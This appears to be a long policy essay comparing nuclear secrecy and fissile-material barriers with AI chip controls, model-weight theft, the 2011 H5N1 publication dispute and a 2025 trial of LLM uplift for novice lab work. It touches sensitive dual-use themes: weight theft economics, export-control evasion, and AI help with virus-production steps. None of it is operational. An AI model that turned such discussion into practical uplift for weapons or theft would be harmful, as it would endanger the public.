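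Historians disagree about how much the report helped the Soviet Union. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use, because spies had already supplied much of its contents, and that it mainly confirmed their sometimes unreliable intelligence. Gordin thinks it was a serious loss. In his account, Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers who were new to the subject. He concludes that Groves guarded the most technical secrets but underestimated how much time a rival could save by knowing the general outline.

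Both can be right, because stolen and published information reached different people. Kurchatov kept stolen documents in his desk and could not tell most of his staff where his ideas came from. Anyone could read a published book, so once it was out, the Soviet project could train people with information it had previously had to hide from them.

Deleting a sentence from the report also revealed a secret. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products build up, absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Groves's staff had meant to leave this out, and they deleted it before the second release. Within a few months, Soviet readers had compared the two versions line by line and noticed the deletion. They learned from it that the problem was important, which they might not have guessed from one sentence in a long book.

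### Where "one to two years" comes from

Many sources estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, often without much reasoning. Ord traces the higher figure to Rhodes, who argued that the Soviet Union learned about the plutonium route in March 1943 and would otherwise have had to wait until August 1945, 29 months later. The Federation of American Scientists also estimated about two years in 1994, citing only "some estimates". More recently, History Today's *Catching Fuchs* estimated that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union six months to two years.

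Soviet scientists gave similar figures. Georgy Flerov, who had noticed the silence in Western journals in 1942, told an interviewer that the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Khariton told Higgins that they had saved two or three years.

Khariton's answer is striking because he had reason to play down the spies' contribution. After the Soviet Union collapsed, former KGB officers claimed much of the credit for the bomb, and *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejected the idea that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, had been responsible for it. Khariton had also seen the stolen designs, unlike most of his colleagues. Many of them attributed Kurchatov's good guesses to brilliant intuition, or assumed that another secret group was working on the same problem. Their memories of having solved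 everything themselves are therefore weak evidence that they did.

Shortages and delays are also reasons to prefer a lower figure. A head start of 29 months in knowledge does not produce a bomb 29 months sooner if the project is short of something else. In 1943 the Soviet Union had a couple of tonnes of uranium, and a graphite reactor needed about 50, so the project probably spent part of the head start waiting for uranium. The project also ran late even with the stolen design. Kurchatov originally promised a bomb in 1947, but he missed that date partly because he had to close a plutonium reactor for a year.

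Two events in 1951 suggest that the Soviet Union would have needed about two more years to test its first bomb without the stolen design. That year it tested an implosion bomb of its own design and obtained its first highly enriched uranium, which would have allowed a simple gun-type bomb. In 1946, before anyone in the West had identified Fuchs as a spy, American intelligence forecast that the first Soviet bomb might come between 1950 and 1953, one to four years later than it did.

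But 1951 is only a rough guide, partly because Stalin preferred to copy the Americans. Khariton and his colleagues had been working on their own design in 1945 and were reluctant to drop it. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that the American way was long and expensive and that Soviet scientists should find their own. Stalin thought copying was the fastest and most reliable method, and Khariton came to agree that they should first build a bomb they knew would work. By Khariton's account, the Soviet design that followed was much smaller than the copy and twice as powerful.

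The decision to copy the American design makes the spies look more indispensable than they were. Stalin chose that design because he wanted certainty, so its use does not show that his physicists were unable to design a bomb themselves. If they had worked on their own bomb from the start, they might have finished it before 1951. But they would have lacked Fuchs's warning about plutonium and the stolen papers that helped their work on enrichment. About two years still seems a reasonable guess for the time espionage saved, but one or three would also fit the evidence.

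Haynes adds that espionage saved the Soviet Union resources as well as time. The Americans had tried several ways of separating uranium and making plutonium, some of which failed or proved extremely expensive. Soviet planners learned which ones to avoid, and this mattered a great deal to a country that the war had devastated.

### What the spies could not bring

When Flerov gave his estimate, he added that Soviet scientists had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium at home. The samples that spies smuggled out were tiny. Nunn May's uranium weighed less than a thousandth of a gram, while the first Soviet bomb contained 6.5 kilograms of plutonium. By contrast, someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product.

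*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that a spy can wipe out the leading AI project's lead if it comes from a simple idea, but that stolen ideas about algorithms will probably not help a rival much if the leader is ahead because it has more computing power.

The Soviet Union already had scientists who could use what it stole. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) recounts that Soviet physicists had trained with Ernest Rutherford in Cambridge and built Europe's first cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. The state then created new industries and a secret city for the weapons work. A country with the same 10,000 pages but without such scientists or the power to command an economy would have gained far less.

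Uranium was the most urgent problem. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany that was due to become the Soviet zone, but a Soviet team that included Khariton found another 100 tons hidden in a German town. Kurchatov said this find brought his first experimental reactor forward by a year, a gain comparable to much of what the spies achieved. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the mountains of the Soviet zone, and others later turned up in Central Asia, where, according to The New York Review of Books, prisoners worked the mines. By 1951 the Soviet project had more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it.

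## Fissile material and AI chips as physical barriers

The Soviet Union had a stolen bomb design but still had to search for uranium. Two groups of American physicists tried to design a bomb from published sources alone, one in 1945 to protest secrecy and the other in the 1960s as paid work for a government laboratory. Both got further than the authorities expected of outsiders, but neither had the plutonium to build a bomb.

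Some writers on AI policy hope that governments can control AI chips as they control plutonium and enriched uranium.

### The Pennsylvania physicists

In the autumn of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania gave a series of seminars on nuclear fission and the bomb. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes them as five staff members and four graduate students, led by William Stephens, an assistant professor of physics. They had spent the war working on radar, so they had no legal duty to keep the Manhattan Project's secrets. None of them was an expert on the topic they presented, and the lecturer on the new elements beyond uranium had trained as an astronomer. They wanted to show that any competent physicist could do the same.

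The Pennsylvania group read the Smyth Report and prewar papers on fission, and filled in the gaps themselves. The Smyth Report mentioned only the gun method, but the group also described implosion in general terms. American officials regarded even the word "implosion" as secret, and did not declassify the idea until 1951, two years after the Soviet Union tested an implosion bomb.

When the group submitted its manuscript for review in 1946, an official accused it of having seen secret reports, because it knew the word "implosion" and the rate at which the Americans made plutonium. Stephens answered that the word was in Webster's dictionary and that Niels Bohr had given the rate in the *New York Times*.

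Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director of Los Alamos, advised the War Department to make no comment, because asking for particular sentences to be cut would tell the authors which guesses were right. General Groves insisted on removing the section on bomb design anyway, and the authors agreed. The book came out without that section in late 1948, and apparently nobody reviewed it. By then the authors had sent out 30 or 40 copies of the original, and their publisher had lost the list of recipients.

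William Parsons, a senior Los Alamos officer who had flown on the Hiroshima mission, suspected the physicists of testing their guesses on friends from the laboratory by watching their reactions. Nobody can rule that out. In addition, the group had worked out only the principle of implosion, and the hard part at Los Alamos had been making it work.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s, four countries had tested a bomb, and American analysts were worrying about the next country to do so, which they called the "Nth country". In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists to design a bomb for such a country. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has declassified about this Nth Country Experiment.

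David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published literature and have a computer run calculations for them, but they had to avoid all classified information. The design had to have a "militarily significant" yield, enough for a few bombs to change a small nation's relations with other countries. The physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a weapons designer's facial expression might give something away.

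Livermore had expected the job to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and presented the design for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and wrote that they could have produced a gun-type design much sooner. Two laboratory reviewers remarked that the government of an Nth country might care less about scientific appeal and more about quick results.

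The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. In a notice from the time, the State Department called the design workable. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, told him the weapon would have exploded with a force of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb's.

Wellerstein is more doubtful in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment* (2012). He points out that the government has blacked out nearly all of the technical evaluation. The surviving fragments mention disagreements with Livermore's own calculations and suggest that the designers were too confident about the yield. American and Soviet designers had calibrated their equations against a long series of test explosions, but the young physicists could not. Wellerstein suspects that their bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, though he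 calls this a hunch.

Neither the State Department notice nor Frank's remark settles whether the design would have worked, because neither includes calculations that outsiders can check. The experiment is good evidence that capable people can get far towards a design using open sources, but weaker evidence that the result would have worked as intended. The physicists were also unusually capable. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. He also thought that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

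Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, the designers knew from the start that a bomb could be built, and they had twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Secrecy about the design would therefore have lost much of its value by the 1960s even without spying at Los Alamos.

The design had taken two or three people with access to a library and some computer time. The same report estimated that a typical plant to produce the plutonium would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including the wages of several hundred people.

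### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The original bomb programme was even more lopsided. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives its spending to the end of 1945 in the dollars of the time:

| Site or item | Main purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
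| Special operating materials | Mostly uranium, with some graphite and fluorine | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | Research outside the main sites | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | A backup in case graphite failed | $27 million | 1% |

In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein argues that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one. Nearly three-quarters of the money went on building plants and other start-up costs, and the rest on running them. Los Alamos, the famous part of the project, received 4% of the total. Germany never got close to industrial production, which he thinks explains its failure to build a bomb better than any mistake in physics does.

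The first five nuclear powers were slow to follow one another. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* dates the first Soviet test to 29 August 1949, the British to 3 October 1952, the French to 13 February 1960 and the Chinese to 16 October 1964. Even Britain, whose physicists had worked at Los Alamos and knew how the bomb was built, needed seven years after the American test to test its own.

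Together with the costs, these dates suggest that a shortage of plutonium and enriched uranium slowed the spread of the bomb more than ignorance of its design did. The dates cannot isolate the effect of the shortage, because governments began their programmes at different times and with different urgency. Britain, for example, did not formally decide to build a bomb until 1947.

Secrecy still contributed to the shortage of fissile material. According to Wellerstein, the Smyth Report could disclose a good deal of physics because physicists around the world already knew much of it. It left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the large production plants, which were harder to work out. The most useful technical secrets were often about how to make fissile material, so keeping them reinforced the physical barrier.

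### Centrifuges and the falling cost of enrichment

The barrier was also lower than it looked in 1945. Oak Ridge was so expensive because its methods of enriching uranium were inefficient. Engineers in several countries had tried centrifuges during the war and given up. Soon afterwards, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got them to work, and Ord reports that centrifuges became about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives. The changes to the design were fairly minor and used existing engineering techniques. The wartime teams seem to have failed mainly because they settled on a basic design too early.

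Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that better manufacturing tools and wider access to information should eventually put enrichment within reach of even developing countries, and that there is evidence this has already happened. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied the history of the gas centrifuge and found, according to MIT News, that today's nonproliferation policies would not have prevented countries from developing centrifuges in the past.

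If Kemp is right, the difficulty of getting fissile material explains the slow spread of the bomb in the 1940s and 1950s better than it explains why so few countries have one now. Many governments that could build one have presumably decided against it. His work also undermines the idea that physical barriers are independent of knowledge. Engineers learned to do more with a smaller plant even though uranium ore became no richer, and AI developers are learning to do more with fewer chips at a much faster rate.

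### The case for treating chips like uranium

Advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and developers train their largest models on many thousands at once. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that only a handful of companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, can manufacture the most advanced ones. These manufacturers can see a good deal about the designs they produce. Chips and data centres are also the only ingredients of AI research with a notable physical footprint, so a government can count chips, which it can't do with ideas.

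The comparison with uranium is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and to keep the chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In Hatz's summary, they combine this with protection for model weights and technical safeguards against misuse, so they evidently don't think controlling chips would be enough.

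Critics who object that AI is a general-purpose technology can say the same of its chips. Controls on plutonium inconvenience very few businesses, but controls on AI chips can affect many more, because the chips used to train a dangerous model can also be used to translate documents, detect bank fraud or design medicines.

Inspectors can learn a lot about what a uranium sample's owner could do with it by measuring its enrichment. Fuel for most power stations contains a few per cent of uranium-235, while weapons programmes usually want around 90 per cent. Inspectors can't measure a chip in this way, because it does the same arithmetic whatever the model is for. Hickey, another of the scholars in Hatz's review, concludes from the history of missile treaties that inspectors need to be able to distinguish permitted systems from forbidden ones. For AI, they would have to find out what software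 the chips were running, which would involve looking at information that companies regard as valuable.

Baker (2023) is more hopeful, arguing that the problems of verifying an AI treaty might be reduced to ones nuclear inspectors have already dealt with if governments concentrate on the chips and prepare verification methods in advance. A political objection is that controls run by a group of advanced countries could entrench the division between countries that have the technology and those that don't. States without nuclear weapons have long made the same complaint about the nuclear rules.

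Critics are right that having AI chips is much weaker evidence of bad intentions than having plutonium. Chips could still be a useful point of control for the largest projects, because a purchase of 50,000 chips is easy to notice even if the buyer's purpose is unclear.

### How much computing a discovery needs

The number of chips needed for a given result is falling quickly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, so a result that takes 2,000 chips now would take eight or nine of the same chips, with the same training time.

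This is an extrapolation, and the trend may not last. It also applies to a fixed level of capability. Developers keep spending more on the most capable models, and those models keep improving, so a small group that matches today's best models in five years will still be behind the best models of that time. If today's best models are already dangerous, the group's model will be dangerous too, even though it is behind.

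Researchers bring these costs down by finding better methods, and Barnett, who works at MIRI, studied how much computing they needed to find them. He catalogued 36 innovations behind two well-documented open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of arithmetic operations in the experiments and how many operations the hardware could do per second.

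The hardware an innovation needs and the total computation it uses can differ a great deal. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight older chips. Together they had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, the Nvidia chip that Barnett uses as his standard. ZeRO, a method of spreading training across many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s but hardly any total computation, because its inventors only had to show that the method ran properly. A quarter of the innovations used negligible computation.

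Barnett then asked how many of the 36 methods could have been developed under a legal limit on computing. Limiting everyone to eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server, would have ruled out only about half. So would a limit on total operations equal to the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that limits on computing alone would not dramatically slow the discovery of better methods, and that American export controls are unlikely to dramatically slow it in rival states.

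Barnett's figures could understate or overstate how many chips an innovation needs. They cover published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts, much of the later work that shows whether an idea still helps in a large model, and any discoveries that the leading American companies have kept secret. But researchers who used 50 H100s could have managed with fewer by running them for longer or using them more efficiently.

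The follow-up work may be the most important omission. Scher, also at MIRI, says that a cluster of eight H100s is small enough to be effectively undetectable, but adds that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, and that some of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. A researcher with one server might invent an advance as important as the transformer without being able to tell it apart from a dozen ideas that don't work. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so skill is a barrier as well.

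Small-scale discovery is also getting harder. In Barnett's data, the hardware used for a typical innovation became about 2.1 times as powerful each year, and the number of operations, where it was not negligible, grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If this continues, the median innovation of 2028 will use around 1,000 H100s. Meanwhile, reproducing an old result is getting cheaper, so chips may limit new discoveries for some time while doing less and less to stop people from reproducing earlier ones.

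### American export controls since 2022

The United States has tried to use the chip barrier against China. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, which it could legally sell to China. A year later the department changed the limits to cover the H800 too, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

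In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a much broader rule. It would have limited chip exports to most of the world and, for the first time, controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

The US rules on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, and that summer it agreed to allow sales again in return for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to allow case-by-case review of such sales. By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying American chips because it wanted them to use Chinese ones.

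Smugglers also supplied the Chinese market. On the day of Trump's announcement about the H200, the Justice Department said it had shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Chips are small and valuable, they emit no radiation, and a smuggler can relabel them or route them through another country. Chinese companies could also legally rent computing in data centres abroad, which the 2022 and 2023 rules on chip shipments did not prevent.

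Chinese models show both how the controls hold developers back and how far engineers can work around them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's own account, reports that DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on just 2,048 H800s. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the total as 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse.

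Much of the elevenfold difference comes from V3's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, or fragment of text. Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about eleven times as many.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing models close to the frontier. That seems right, but DeepSeek's V3 is a poor test of whether the controls slow a country down. DeepSeek used a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules, so V3 is weak evidence of what a Chinese company could have done without such chips. Some people also doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the chip-hours leave out the research and failed experiments before the final training run. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem had never been money but the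 ban on advanced chips. He had some interest in saying so, but a company that wanted more chips and couldn't buy them was probably worse off.

China has also been developing its own hardware. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how to run DeepSeek's models on 384 linked Huawei processors. Running a finished model is generally less demanding than training a new one, so Chinese chips can more easily start replacing American ones for this task. The controls will probably limit the size of the models Chinese companies can train, and the number of customers they can serve, more than their knowledge of how to build models.

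### A stolen bomb design and stolen weights

A thief who obtained the unredacted final report of the Nth Country Experiment would save about three person-years of physics. Even a perfect design would be the cheapest part of the project. To make the plutonium, he would still have to build a $60 million plant (at 1960s prices), buy uranium, hire several hundred people, and keep the whole operation secret or defend it. He would also need people who could machine the parts and handle the explosives safely.

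Another thief copies the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Anyone can download that model from DeepSeek, but its size makes the example realistic. If each of its 671 billion weights takes up one byte, the file is 671 gigabytes. An H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine could just hold the file. The thief also needs memory for the text the model is working on, and would probably use two standard servers with eight chips each. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the servers cost $48 an hour.

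DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for nearly two months to produce its model's weights. Someone who steals the weights needs 16 chips to run them and doesn't need a chip factory. The thief can also give ten accomplices a complete copy of the model, whereas ten kilograms of stolen plutonium divided among ten accomplices would leave each with one kilogram.

But 16 chips will not serve millions of people. DeepSeek groups 32 H800s into a unit just to process incoming prompts, and a company with many customers needs many of these units. A state that wanted thousands of copies of a stolen model to work day and night on weapons research or hacking would need a data centre, and might have trouble getting the chips. The thief also lacks the means to train a successor, and the stolen model will fall behind as others improve. Chips therefore limit how widely and for how long the thief can exploit the model,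 but they do little to stop a small group that needs only one copy for an attack.

A closer nuclear equivalent to stealing model weights is stealing fissile material, because the thief doesn't need the expensive plant that produced it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Selden, one of the Nth Country physicists, said a key question was whether terrorists could make a bomb from plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He thought a technically skilled group with plenty of resources could.

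## The H5N1 bird flu experiments and the laboratory as a barrier

Many university virology departments already have the equipment needed to alter a dangerous virus. The work does not require an enrichment plant, and a virus makes its own copies. In 2011 two laboratories announced strains of bird flu that could spread between mammals, and an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods. The board changed its mind just over three months later. Since then the US government has mostly tried to control such research by deciding which experiments to fund, before there are any results to withhold.

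### What the two teams wanted to know

H5N1 is a type of influenza that mainly infects birds. People who catch it from poultry often die, but they rarely pass it on. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 860 confirmed human cases and 454 deaths between 2003 and 2018, a death rate of about 53 per cent. Doctors probably miss many mild cases, so the true rate may be much lower. But the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people with a death rate of about 2.5 per cent, so even a much milder H5N1 would be a catastrophe if it spread easily.

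Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between mammals. If so, health officials could watch for the relevant genetic changes in wild viruses. Working separately and using different methods, both teams made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier presented his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both studies.

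### The request to leave out the methods

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board worried about terrorism. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that it also feared the details would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely.

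The board could not force anyone to comply. A member of Fouchier's team said they had "grudgingly agreed" to revise their paper, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, replied that knowledge of the virus might be essential for developing treatments. Kawaoka pointed out that his virus did not kill ferrets.

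The request also came late. Fouchier had already told a conference that the experiment worked, and the argument over his paper made the news around the world. The board could still protect the methods, but it was now widely known that the experiment was possible and that it alarmed American security experts. The dispute had become what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Szilard had failed to get a comparable agreement from physicists in 1939. The virologists probably found their pause easier to accept because it was temporary and the two leading teams had already finished the experiments for which they would get credit.

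### Why nobody could arrange vetted access

The obvious compromise was to publish the conclusions and give the methods privately to scientists who needed them. Alberts wanted a written government plan for this before *Science* would agree to cut anything. American officials started work on one but never had a system ready to use.

One difficulty was deciding who should be on the list of approved readers. The mutations were most useful to people testing poultry and patients in countries where H5N1 was circulating, such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam. A list of a dozen famous virologists would have left out most of these people, but a thousand readers could hardly have kept the mutations secret. A list drawn up in Washington could also have revived a dispute over virus samples. Indonesia had stopped sharing its samples in 2007 because it expected rich countries to turn them into vaccines it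 could not afford, and WHO members had only just agreed on fairer rules for sharing.

American law offered little middle ground either. A 1985 presidential directive, which Lewis and colleagues quote, calls for fundamental research to stay unrestricted as far as possible. The government can classify exceptions, but a veterinary laboratory in Jakarta could not use a classified paper. If the methods stayed unclassified, members of the public might request them under freedom of information law. Export rules exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, so if the methods were withheld from publication, scientists might also have needed licences to send them to foreign colleagues.

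In February 2012 a WHO meeting, attended mainly by influenza researchers, concluded that nobody could set up restricted access quickly enough and that it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay. The participants had a professional interest in openness, but their practical objections to restricted access were valid. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors". Secrecy might hinder a terrorist, but even a delay would deprive the people monitoring wild H5N1 of information they could use.

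The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider the revised papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further revision. NIH explained that the information applied directly to ongoing influenza work, and that the board had also considered security information and unpublished data on the disease. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

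### A licence to send a manuscript

Meanwhile the Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of controlled technology. European rules require a licence to send information outside the European Union about how to make certain pathogens, but they exempt basic scientific research. Fouchier thought the exemption covered his work. He applied under protest and received a licence in April 2012. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether the exemption applied.

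Export law has one advantage over an advisory board: a government can punish people who break the law. But the Dutch government controlled only one of the two papers. If it had refused the licence, *Nature* could still have published Kawaoka's paper.

### Deciding before the experiment

The day before the board reversed itself, the US government issued a policy for reviewing the dual-use biology it funded. It covered seven types of experiment on a short list of dangerous germs and toxins. Lewis and colleagues note that one can easily think of hazardous work that such lists would miss.

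In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to transmit. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. Under guidance issued that year, a government panel was to review proposals to create potential pandemic pathogens before any funding decision, but it reviewed few. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, the NSABB acknowledged that federal policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant work.

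In May 2024, a new policy combined and broadened these systems. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a reprint of a report from *Science*, links the change to COVID-19 and concerns about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the earlier rules, gave the new policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky projects.

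NIH (2025) planned to apply the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. That June, NIH (2025) announced it would terminate support for projects that met the order's definition. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines for the new policy had passed and none had been issued.

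The replacement came in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that are likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen easier to transmit and changing which species it infects. If a project only has the potential to produce one of them, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and those who make a false statement can lose federal funding for up to five years.

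In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for a group campaigning against such research, says he believes the policy bans experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Their results match the list of outcomes, but officials must also judge how much harm could follow and, under a footnote, weigh the possible medical benefits. Lipsitch thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology said in a public statement reported by CIDRAP that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

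The policy barely addresses publication. It suggests that journals could consider stricter review for some papers, but does not require it. But its definition of harm to society includes information hazards, so an agency can refuse to fund an experiment because of what other people might learn from it, even if the laboratory would be perfectly safe.

The prohibition does not cover private research, which the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described in November as a matter for further legislation. The policy also lets scientists design new pathogens on a computer, unless the work involves foreign countries or institutions on a government list. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to tell research institutions how to comply, and the institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the new review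 system exists.

### What the reader of a paper still lacks

Someone who reads Fouchier's paper still has to obtain the virus, keep cells alive to grow it in, and avoid catching it. Much of this takes tacit knowledge. For example, a beginner may read in a protocol to continue when the cells look healthy, without yet knowing what healthy cells look like. Lewis and colleagues think this kind of know-how may be an important barrier to misuse because scientists seldom write it down.

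Obtaining the virus has become easier. Companies make DNA to order, and in 2018 researchers published an account of rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from its genetic sequence. DNA suppliers can check orders for dangerous sequences, which makes them biology's closest equivalent to a uranium plant that inspectors can monitor. A new American standard, effective 13 October 2026, calls for suppliers to check for sequences with dangerous functions as well as ones that resemble known threats. Eleven days before that date, Ram pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

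The RAND working paper gives the example of al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who began an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. His group set up a basic laboratory and started growing bacteria, but it never carried out the planned attack. RAND presents this as a warning about publishing detailed methods. The case also suggests that papers and a basic laboratory were not enough, but the evidence is limited because the American invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001 cut the programme short.

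### A trial with 153 novices

AI chatbots might replace some of this missing experience, since a beginner can describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy.

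The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They turned off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a very important effect. The results are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

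AI may have helped a little with individual tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added later, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

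The models were least useful where the participants most needed an expert, often giving wrong DNA sequences and recommending the wrong materials for assembling them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

The five people who succeeded without AI had no teacher and completed the core sequence within eight weeks, so the skill barrier does not stop every beginner. But they were given a stocked laboratory and did not have to work in secret or handle a dangerous virus. A real group might also include a trained biologist, who would need a different kind of help.

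### Signs that the barrier is falling

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The best models at that time already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The trial shows that a high score on such a test can overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory, but it does not show how long this gap between test scores and practical help will last.

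In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies called these measures precautions, and neither claimed to have shown that a novice could succeed.

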